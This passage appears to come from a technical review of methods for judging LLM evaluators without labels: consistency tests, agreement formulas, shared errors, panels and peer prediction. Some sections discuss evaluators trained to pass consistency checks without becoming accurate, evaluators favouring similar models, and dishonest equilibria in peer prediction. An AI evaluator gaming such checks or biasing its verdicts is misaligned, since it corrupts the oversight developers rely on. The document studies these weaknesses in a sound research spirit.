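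Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate the effect of the wording from real differences in quality. Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing, and Land and Bikel used another member of it to find wrong labels. Choi and colleagues had each evaluator grade the same work with an original prompt and three altered versions, which contained typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then modelled the probability that item $j$ gets a score of at least $k$ under prompt version $p$:

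$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)}$$

The parameter $\theta_j$ is the quality of item $j$, which is the same under every prompt version. The parameter $\alpha_p$ is how sharply scores under version $p$ respond to quality, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which an item becomes more likely than not to score $k$ or higher. If an evaluator's scores shift when only the wording changes, the shift appears in $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_{pk}$ instead of $\theta_j$.

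The researchers computed two figures from the fitted model. The first, $C_V$, measures how much the prompt version affects the spread of quality among items that get the same score, and an evaluator passes if $C_V$ is at most 0.10. The second, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and should be at least 0.70.

None of the seven evaluators passed on all 20 criteria. GPT-4o passed on three of the four criteria for summaries but failed on coherence, where its $C_V$ was 0.29. Every evaluator failed when judging whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, with $\rho$ between 0.34 and 0.53. When the researchers gave GPT-4o more detailed instructions and had it reason before scoring, its $C_V$ for the naturalness of dialogue fell from 0.28 to 0.01. A developer can therefore sometimes fix prompt sensitivity by improving the prompt, without changing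 the model.

The main limitation of this method is that it estimates quality, $\theta_j$, from the evaluator's own scores, so an evaluator that consistently rewarded length could get a high $\rho$. Choi and colleagues compare the estimates with human ratings in a second phase, but that check depends on the human ratings being right.

An evaluator's verdicts can also depend on the scoring scale. In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) had five models score the same responses on different scales. Scores from 1 to 5 matched scores from 1 to 10 fairly well, but matched ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" less well. Yes/no verdicts matched the ten-point scores poorly on all four criteria.

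A mismatch between scales is weaker evidence of error than a contradiction after a swap, because a 3 out of 5 and a 7 out of 10 may express the same opinion. The evaluator clearly contradicts itself only if it scores one reply above another on a five-point scale and below it on a ten-point scale.

### Comparing three or more replies

An evaluator can also contradict itself across different pairs. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. If it prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a cycle. An evaluator could pass every swap test and still produce a cycle, for instance if it judged A against B on accuracy, B against C on clarity and C against A on tone.

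A cycle proves an error only if the replies have a true order from best to worst. Then one or two of the three verdicts are wrong. If a share $t$ of all triples are cycles, the evaluator's accuracy lies between $t/3$ and $1 - t/3$. This range is wider than the one from swapped pairs, so cycles rule out fewer evaluators.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the evaluator judges each pair correctly with probability $a$, independently of the others. A cycle occurs if it gets only A against C wrong, or gets only A against C right:

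$$\Pr[\text{cycle}] = a^2(1-a) + a(1-a)^2 = a(1-a)$$

An evaluator with 90% accuracy produces cycles in 9% of triples, and so does one with 10% accuracy, which prefers the worse reply 90% of the time. Random guessing produces the most cycles, in 25% of triples.

The test needs few extra verdicts. Comparing ten replies in every possible pair takes 45 verdicts, which contain 120 triples to check. Cycles also prevent a developer from ranking replies from best to worst.

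### Checking logical relations

Logical checks use questions whose correct answers constrain each other. If an evaluator answers "yes" when asked whether a reply meets a criterion, it should answer "no" when asked whether the reply fails to meet it. This catches evaluators that tend to answer "yes" to everything. One criterion can also imply another. If an evaluator marks a reply about magnesium sulfate as naming every warning sign, it must also mark the reply as naming slow breathing, which is one of those signs.

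Fluri and colleagues first tried this approach on chess, where programs already play far better than people. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, on pairs of positions that must have the same value. For example, rotating the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Swapping White's and Black's situations should also leave the score unchanged for the player to move.

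Leela was usually consistent. Across 200,000 pawnless positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed its score by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. But some failures were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black had a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. A beginner can see that these estimates conflict, even though no person could reliably correct Leela's judgments.

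At a failure rate of 0.09%, a tester would need to sample about 3,300 positions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The researchers found up to nine times as many large failures by using an algorithm that evolved positions to make the contradictions worse. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

For forecasting, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for probabilities and quantities. The table shows how often each model's answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

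| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrased questions get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall do so over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models are now old, but their results suggest that harder checks can keep finding errors after easier ones stop. GPT-4 was much more consistent on the simple rules but hardly better on Bayes' rule. Randomness explained little of the inconsistency. When the researchers repeated identical questions instead of paraphrasing them, they saw less than a fifth as many large discrepancies.

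Their legal experiments are closest to grading, since the models gave a verdict on each case. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The researchers then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), the model first denied bail but approved it after they made the record worse. In another experiment, a smaller model predicted whether a court would find a human rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact rarely changed the prediction. Paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of its "violation" predictions.

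*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether models agree with their own earlier work. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then tried to solve the rewritten question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ten models averaged 0.40. A model that fails this test may have rewritten the question badly or solved it badly, and the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

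### What a consistent evaluator can still get wrong

An evaluator that always prefers the longer reply would pass all the tests that apply to pairwise comparisons. It gives the same verdict when the tester repeats the prompt, swaps the replies or rewords the instructions. It never produces a cycle, because replies can be ranked by length. If the tester asks which reply is worse, it picks the shorter one. But its verdicts are correct only when the longer reply is better.

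No current evaluator is likely to be that crude. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in any of their 21 models, though they used only one grading prompt. But the same argument applies to any fixed preference, such as one for a confident tone. Someone who suspects a preference can test for it, for instance by padding one reply without changing its content and checking that the verdict stays the same, but this can't be done for preferences nobody has thought of.

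Most of these tests also miss the problem Chen and colleagues found, where verdicts stay the same when they should change. The bail experiment is more informative here because it specifies which way a verdict may move when the facts change.

### Whether consistent evaluators are more accurate

Consistency can't prove that an evaluator is accurate, but it could still predict accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tested this with forecasts, which can be scored once the outcome is known. It gave forecasters built on eight language models ten logical checks and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores.

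They measured each contradiction by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$ and its negation probability $q$, the profit is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

This is zero when $p + q = 1$. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the threshold the researchers used for failing a check.

The table shows correlations between contradictions and Brier scores. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

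| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| $P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The choice of check matters. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to everything. This strategy fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks that this strategy fails were the best predictors of accuracy. On the market questions, one of those three was among the weakest predictors, so whether a check can be passed this way explains only part of why some checks predict accuracy better than others.

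Some of the correlation reflects that better models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the correlations for the combined checks. A second measure of contradictions correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. The researchers also tested a limited set of forecasters and left out those that did worse than always answering 50%.

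Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, found an even stronger overall correlation with a different kind of consistency. They had 24 models act as evaluators and compare replies from pairs of chatbots to many questions. If an evaluator gives chatbot $i$ a share $p_{ij}$ of the wins over chatbot $j$, its consistency score is

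$$1 - 4\,\overline{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}$$

where the bar is an average over pairs of chatbots, weighted by the number of comparisons. The score is 1 if the same chatbot always wins and 0 if every pair splits evenly. It correlated at 0.91 with the evaluators' own Elo scores, which are ratings based on people's votes in chatbot comparisons. Among the strongest models, however, the correlation was only 0.12. The measure separates weak models from strong ones, which a developer could usually do anyway, but it doesn't help to choose among the strong ones.

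The score also predicts how much people like a model's replies, not how accurately the model grades. A perfect evaluator can score lower than a biased one. If one chatbot gives the better reply to 80% of questions, a perfect evaluator scores 0.36 on that pair of chatbots. If the same chatbot gives the longer reply to 95% of questions, an evaluator that always prefers the longer reply scores 0.81.

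Lee and colleagues found that a more capable model is not always a more consistent evaluator. Of their five models, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best chatbot, but the much smaller Mistral 7B usually graded more consistently. Mistral's scores also correlated better with GPT-4's on three of the four criteria. These models are several generations old, and agreement with GPT-4 is only weak evidence of accuracy.

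Mancoridis and Hitzig even found that, among ten models, the more self-consistent ones more often repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The association remained after the researchers accounted for scores on a medical exam (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept.

This is a reason for caution but not good evidence that consistency causes mistakes. The comparison is mainly between ten models, and most of the association depended on one of the twelve tests. In that test, a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that readily approves whatever it reads could look consistent and also accept bad medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate this tendency from consistency. The mistakes were also in medical answers, not in grading.

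### Training evaluators to be consistent

Once developers train evaluators to pass consistency tests, passing them becomes weaker evidence of accuracy. An evaluator can become more consistent by learning more about the subject, because correct verdicts don't contradict each other. But it can also become more consistent by following a simple rule, such as preferring the longer reply, and training that rewards only consistency rewards both.

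Two experiments suggest that improving consistency without retraining a model may bring only narrow gains. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Violations of Bayes' rule also rose, though there were too few questions to support a firm conclusion.

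Paleka and colleagues also built a system that corrects a forecaster's contradictions. It puts several related questions to GPT-4o-mini, finds the consistent probabilities that a bettor would use to exploit the model's answers, and returns the corrected forecast. Correcting for negation made the forecasts more consistent under negation, and repeating the correction increased that consistency further. But it didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate or improve their consistency on other checks.

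The researchers therefore warn that a model trained on consistency could improve its score without getting better at forecasting. They suggest drawing checks at random from a large set during training, or having a second model look for checks that the first is likely to fail. A developer can also reserve some kinds of check for testing. This would expose an evaluator that had learned to pass the particular checks used in training, but not one that consistently applied a wrong rule.

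## Estimating accuracy from agreement and disagreement among evaluators

Consistency tests look for contradictions among one evaluator's verdicts, but a developer can also run several evaluators on the same items and compare their verdicts. If the evaluators make mistakes independently, their agreement rates are enough to estimate each one's accuracy without an answer key. Accurate evaluators agree often because they usually reach the correct answer, while independent mistakes coincide only by chance.

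The idea comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate doctors' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. R Documentation's *Anaesthetist ratings for patient suitability for surgery* describes their data, in which five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. For yes/no verdicts, the method works as follows:

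1. Guess the correct verdict on each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as the answer key and estimate each grader's error rates.
3. Guess the correct verdicts again, giving more weight to the graders who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If a grader with accuracy $a$ is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items, the right weight for its vote is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. A 90% accurate grader gets a weight of 2.20, an 80% grader 1.39, and a 70% grader 0.85, so the two weaker graders together narrowly outvote the strongest.

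Each repetition makes the estimates fit the observed verdicts at least as well as before. But Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that the process can settle on a solution that isn't the best, especially if the first guesses were poor.

### The three-way formula

When three evaluators give yes/no verdicts, a short formula can estimate their accuracy without repeated guessing. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used this formula in *Fast and Three-rious* to estimate the accuracy of error-prone rules for labelling training data.

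Code each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1. Let $v_i$ be evaluator $i$'s verdict on an item and $y$ the correct one. The product $v_i y$ is +1 when the evaluator is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is $2a_i - 1$, where $a_i$ is the evaluator's accuracy. Since $y^2 = 1$, we also have

$$v_1 v_2 = (v_1 y)(v_2 y)$$

Now suppose the evaluators' errors are independent and don't depend on the true answer. Then the average of this product is the product of the two averages. Writing $m_{12}$ for the average of $v_1 v_2$, we get $m_{12} = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$. The other two pairs give similar equations, and combining all three gives

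$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}$$

Every term on the right-hand side is observable, because $m_{ij}$ is the share of items on which evaluators $i$ and $j$ agree minus the share on which they disagree.

For example, suppose the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The values of $2a_i - 1$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the three products are $m_{12} = 0.48$, $m_{13} = 0.32$ and $m_{23} = 0.24$. A developer who sees only these products can calculate $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. The square root, 0.8, equals $2a_1 - 1$, so $a_1 = 0.9$. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies.

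The formula determines only the square of $2a_1 - 1$, so accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would give the same products as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. To choose between them, the developer has to assume that every evaluator does better than chance.

It also matters that errors don't depend on the true answer. Three evaluators that always say "yes" agree on everything, and the formula would rate all of them 100% accurate. Parisi and colleagues avoid this by using covariances, which subtract each evaluator's average verdict before multiplying. For independent errors, the covariance between two evaluators is

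$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)(1 - b^2)$$

where $\pi_i$ is evaluator $i$'s balanced accuracy and $b$ is the share of items whose correct answer is "yes" minus the share whose correct answer is "no". An evaluator that always says "yes" has a covariance of zero with every other evaluator. A developer who doesn't know $b$ can still rank the evaluators by balanced accuracy, but can't tell how accurate they are.

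Estimates made without an answer key are also noisier. In the example, with 1,000 items, the standard error of evaluator 1's estimated accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.9 with an answer key. The formula therefore needs roughly seven times as many items for the same precision. This is often worthwhile because unlabelled items are easy to collect.

### What happens when evaluators share errors

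Suppose evaluators 2 and 3 now tend to make the same mistakes. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they are both wrong on 15% of items, compared with 6% when their errors were independent. They therefore agree on 80% of items, up from 62%, and $m_{23}$ rises from 0.24 to 0.6. Evaluator 1's errors are still independent of theirs, so the other two products don't change.

| Evaluator | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 2 and 3 share errors |
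|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The best evaluator now looks like the worst. If the developer used these estimates to weight the votes, evaluator 2 would outvote the other two combined, and the panel's accuracy would be 80%, ten points lower than evaluator 1's.

Three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution, so the developer could detect the problem from these data only if the solution were impossible. For instance, if $m_{23}$ rose to 0.7, evaluator 2's estimated accuracy would be 101%.

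With a fourth evaluator, the developer can check for shared errors. Four evaluators have six pairwise products but only four unknown accuracies, and if their errors are independent, then $m_{12}m_{34} = m_{13}m_{24} = m_{14}m_{23}$. If these three quantities differ by more than sampling error, some of the evaluators share errors. Fu and colleagues' method also lets the developer specify which evaluators are likely to share errors, and then uses only groups of three whose errors should be independent.

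Neither safeguard helps if all the evaluators share the same bias. Parisi and colleagues analysed a "cartel", a group of graders that aim at a target other than the truth. Their method can tolerate a small cartel among honest graders. But if every evaluator judges, for example, how confident the writing is, with independent errors, the equations will still hold. The developer will then have estimated how well each evaluator detects confidence rather than correctness.

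### Logical alarms

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) avoids assuming independence by working out which accuracies are possible given the evaluators' verdicts, rather than estimating each evaluator's accuracy. The method raises an alarm if none of these accuracies meets a standard that the developer has set.

The simplest version of the alarm needs only basic arithmetic. In the example with independent errors, evaluators 2 and 3 disagree on 38% of items. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their error rates add up to at least 38%, and at least one of them has an error rate of 19% or more. If the developer requires every evaluator to be more than 81% accurate, the alarm goes off because at least one of the two doesn't meet that requirement.

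When there are more evaluators or more kinds of verdict, the developer starts by assuming how many times each answer appears in the unknown answer key. The developer then uses linear programming, a standard technique for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to find all the possible numbers of correct verdicts for each evaluator. The developer repeats this for every possible combination of answer counts. The alarm goes off only if no combination would allow all the evaluators to meet the standard.

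Shared errors can't cause a false alarm, but they can prevent the alarm from going off when an evaluator falls below the standard. When evaluators 2 and 3 share errors as in the table above, the largest disagreement between any two evaluators falls to 34%, and the alarm goes off only for standards above 83%. In both cases, an alarm set at 75% would not go off, even though evaluator 3 is only 70% accurate. When the alarm does go off, it doesn't show which evaluator is below the standard.

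Even if all the evaluators agree on every item, they could be right on all of the items, none of them, or any number in between.

Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration uses 25 pairs of chatbot replies graded by GPT-4 and a group of researchers. The researchers chose the first reply 5 times, chose the second 10 times and declared 10 ties. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. The paper reports that the alarm would go off if the developer required both graders to be right more than 46% of the time on each kind of item, but these totals don't support that figure. If the first reply was better in 6 pairs and the second in 15, with 4 ties, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of each kind, so the alarm should go off only for standards above two-thirds.

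A companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), sets the standard at 50% for the same graders and reports an alarm. With the corrected threshold, there should have been no alarm, even though GPT-4 fell short of the standard by recognising only one of the seven pairs that human experts had called ties. The method's logic is sound, but the alarm can miss even severe failures.

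### When a flawed evaluator can still rank models

Developers often want to know which of several models is best, and an evaluator of unknown accuracy may be good enough for that. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked out when such an evaluator's verdicts determine the true ranking, which depends on whether the rating scale has two levels or more than two.

Under pass/fail grading, suppose an evaluator passes a share $t$ of a model's good answers and a share $u$ of its bad ones. If a share $g$ of the model's answers are good, its observed pass rate is

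$$gt + (1-g)u$$

The pass rate rises with $g$ whenever $t$ is greater than $u$. So if $t$ and $u$ are the same for every model, ranking the models by pass rate gives the true ranking, even if the developer doesn't know $t$ or $u$. With $t = 0.8$ and $u = 0.3$, a model with 70% good answers has a pass rate of 65%, and one with 60% good answers has a pass rate of 60%.

The ranking can be wrong if the evaluator is more lenient with some models than with others. If it passes half of the weaker model's bad answers, that model's pass rate rises to 68%, above the stronger model's. Vossler and colleagues prove that if each evaluator treats only its own answers differently, two evaluators and four models are enough to recover the ranking.

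With three or more levels, the scores may not determine the ranking even if the evaluator treats all models alike. Suppose an evaluator gives two models these scores:

| Model | Share scored 1 | Share scored 2 | Share scored 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 45% | 25% | 1.95 |
| B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 2.00 |

If every score is correct, B is better. But if the evaluator gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3, the true averages are 2.20 for A and 2.05 for B. Developers can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone, however many they collect. This is a reason to prefer pass/fail criteria, although they discard information about how good an answer is.

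Vossler and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by modelling the evaluators' possible errors statistically and varying how much an evaluator's behaviour could differ between the models being ranked. On three of five benchmarks, the rankings barely changed. On the other two, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 and 0.86 under the most pessimistic setting.

Their method also gave more realistic margins of error. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its 95% intervals contained a model's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for intervals that allowed only for sampling error. On a mathematics benchmark the figures were 74% and 37%, so even the better method understated the uncertainty there.

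### How often models make the same mistakes

The three-way formula depends on independent errors, but language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between accurate models, even those from different companies.

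Another test used one model as the evaluator, with its answers serving as the answer key for other models. The evaluator overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A developer who chose among new evaluators by their agreement with an old one could therefore reject the best one.

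A simple count of agreement can't show how similar two models' mistakes are, since two highly accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this. It has the same form and scale as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

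Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. For each question, it is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. The expected agreement between two independent models is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\right)}$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, $n$ is the number of options, and the last term is averaged over questions.

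Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always answer with full confidence. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65% of questions ($0.64 + 0.04/3$). If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28. Unlike earlier measures that recorded only whether each model was right or wrong, CAPA doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

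Wrong labels might explain some of the overlap in models' errors. Accurate models tend to disagree with a wrong label, which is how Land and Bikel found such labels, and CAPA counts the models' shared correct answer as a shared mistake. But the overlap is substantial even between weaker models, so developers should expect evaluators to share errors unless they have evidence otherwise.

Nine evaluators in the same study also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Because such an evaluator favors some models over others, its pass rates may not rank them correctly.

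### When agreement on averages hides disagreement on items

Evaluators can agree almost perfectly about which models are best and still disagree about individual answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 models. Each model did 100 tasks, and the evaluators scored the results at 11 temperature settings, producing 105,600 evaluations.

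The evaluators' rankings of the 32 models by average score had a correlation of 0.99. But their scores for individual pieces of writing by the same model had an average correlation of 0.72. Agreement was 0.67 on a measure that also penalises one evaluator for being consistently harsher than another.

Averaging over 100 tasks explains much of what Song and colleagues call a paradox, because it removes most of the random variation. The models were also easy to rank because they varied from raw ones that sometimes wrote incoherent text to strong reasoning models. Even so, an evaluator that ranks models well may be too unreliable to decide whether to block a particular reply or to provide a reward for each answer in training.

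Some of the agreement on individual items also came from the shared instructions. When each evaluator wrote its own grading criteria, the correlation fell to about 0.24. Giving them the same headings, such as "content" and "style", restored 62% of the total agreement even though each evaluator still decided what the headings meant.

One task was to write an investor pitch for a tutoring company in China. Claude gave one model's pitch 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, and both praised its professionalism. Neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. The researchers then told the evaluators to write down relevant knowledge and possible biases before grading. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

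In a wider test on writing by two models, this procedure lowered the average correlation between evaluators from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for the other. Song and colleagues conclude that the original agreement came mostly from surface features such as formatting and fluency. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the new procedure also had each evaluator write its own criteria, which would lower agreement by itself. But separate criteria can't explain everything, since agreement rose in education and academic writing. The pitch is better evidence, because anyone can check that the ban existed and that the evaluators who gave high scores ignored it.

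### Panels of evaluators

Developers often combine several evaluators into a panel and take the majority verdict, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far shared errors undermine this. If the errors of $k$ evaluators have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

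Kohli's panel of nine evaluators from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between evaluators was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

The table compares the panel's accuracy, in percent, with its best member's on this task (MNLI) and three other tasks. Kohli produced the last row by simulating evaluators that have the same error patterns but vote independently.

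| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single evaluator | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid and Skene's method did little better than a simple majority vote on one dataset and slightly worse on two. Weighting the evaluators by their measured accuracy also barely helped. The best single evaluator clearly beat the panel on three datasets, although a developer would need labels to identify it. Kohli notes that panels look better in studies that compare them with their average member.

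All nine evaluators agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and their shared verdict was wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the error rate on those items would have been about 0.02%.

Ambiguous items may exaggerate the problem on the first three datasets, where the correct answer was the one most of 100 people chose. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and an evaluator that picks a defensible minority answer is marked wrong. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

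The same pattern appears when models answer questions instead of grading. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select its answer.

### Choosing a more diverse panel

Choosing evaluators from different companies did little to make errors more independent in Kohli's panel. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between evaluators from the same company and 0.39 between those from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Keeping only the best evaluator from each company reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93, because the best evaluators tended to fail on the same hard items. Having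 the evaluators reason before answering also made their errors more similar.

Using evaluators from several companies can still be worthwhile, because a panel dominated by one model family could bias a comparison towards that family's answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that evaluators from all four families it tested favoured their own family's answers.

Choosing evaluators by their measured errors seems to work better than choosing them by company. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate evaluators from a pool of 32, then replaced at most two members with evaluators whose errors overlapped less with those of the other members. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of their independence by 25% to 56%.

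The accuracy gain is small, but it requires no extra evaluators per verdict. Adding evaluators is less promising. By a measure based on shared errors, all 32 together were worth only about two independent votes, roughly the same as Kohli's nine. Li and colleagues also needed labelled items to find the most accurate evaluators and to check that the swaps helped. A developer could use items with known answers for this, but would then have to assume that evaluators that make different errors on those items also do so on work that nobody can check.

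## Peer prediction: rewarding reports that help predict other reports

Peer prediction tries to make honest reporting an evaluator's best strategy even when nobody can check the reports. Comparing verdicts gives evaluators no such incentive. The idea comes from mechanism design, the study of rules that make honest reporting in each participant's interest. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

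Peer prediction scores a report by how much it improves predictions of another person's report. Suppose two people eat at the same restaurant, and the first reports that the fish had gone bad. If that is true, the second person is more likely to complain about the fish too, so the first report helps predict the second. An invented complaint makes the prediction worse, and nobody else has to taste the fish to score the report.

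### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this idea to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Each round of scoring has three roles:

- The source is the participant that earns the score.
- The target is another participant, whose answer the expert tries to predict.
- The expert is a separate model that predicts the target's answer twice, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. It has to be honest but can be much weaker than the participants.

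If the source answers $A_s$ and the target answers $A_t$, the source earns

$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

where the expert supplies both probabilities. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.5 at first. If that rises to 0.8 after it reads the source's answer, the source earns $\ln(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.47. If it falls to 0.4, the source loses about 0.22. Participants take turns in both roles, and each one's final score is its average as a source.

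This works for long answers because a language model can assign a probability to any text. The expert's prompt includes three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so the expert can learn how their answers usually relate.

When the expert's probabilities are right, the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A source that learns nothing new can't increase it by altering its answer. Suppose a source is right on 90% of yes/no questions and a target on 80%, with independent errors and equally many "yes" and "no" answers. They agree 74% of the time, and an honest source earns 0.12 per question on average. A source that reverses all its answers loses 0.38 per question if the expert takes them at face value. But an expert that knows about the reversal can undo it, and the source then earns 0.12 again,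 because a predictable lie can contain as much information as the truth.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting by everyone is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by reporting differently while everyone else is honest. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

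However, a dishonest equilibrium can give the same score as the honest one. If every participant reversed its answers and the expert knew this, the answers would predict each other just as well. Even in the honest equilibrium, a participant with a false belief does best by reporting it, because honesty here means reporting what one believes.

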